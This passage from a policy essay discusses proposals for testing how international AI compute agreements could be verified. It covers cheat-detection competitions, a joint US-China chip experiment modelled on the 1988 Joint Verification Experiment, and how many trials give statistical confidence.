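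IFP wants to expand this into a competition. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements with the others, such as promising to run models but not train them. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already recommended similar exercises. IFP admits that the contestants would be less dangerous than a real intelligence service.

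For work with China, IFP suggests using the official dialogue to discuss which technologies each side would accept and whether the two sides would inspect each other or hire a third party. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua, calls for Chinese and American scientists to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. But Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the community working on treaty verification in mainland China "essentially nonexistent".

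IFP would start with an American consortium because it thinks speed matters more than international support, though it concedes that US government involvement might make other governments trust the equipment less. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, by contrast, American and Soviet experts wrote the plan together and saw each other's instruments before the explosions. If China were offered finished American equipment, it would have good reason to suspect that it contained a hidden transmitter.

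A joint experiment could begin with a few hundred chips in each country, some of them Chinese-made. The host country would train small models on public data, so neither side would have to reveal a valuable model. In some runs the host would obey a mock limit, and in others it would try to exceed the limit without being detected. The visitors would estimate the number of operations by at least two methods, such as power readings and re-running samples, and the host would then disclose the true figure.

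This would correct a weakness of the 1988 experiment, which had no independent figure for the yield. Since the design of a small public model is known, both sides could calculate the correct number of operations and see which method was wrong. They could also repeat the test many times, whereas the two governments exploded only one bomb each. If the visitors caught the host in all of 30 attempts to cheat, they could be 95% confident that the method missed fewer than 10% of such attempts. To be equally confident that it missed fewer than 1%, they would need to catch all of about 300 attempts.

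The experiment would also have to show that the equipment did not reveal the host's secrets. The host could hide a made-up secret in its model and challenge the visitors to recover it from everything their instruments recorded. The two sides would also have to find out whether the checks still worked on thousands of chips without slowing them too much. A good result on a few hundred chips would not prove that, and it would provide no evidence about chips the host had never declared.
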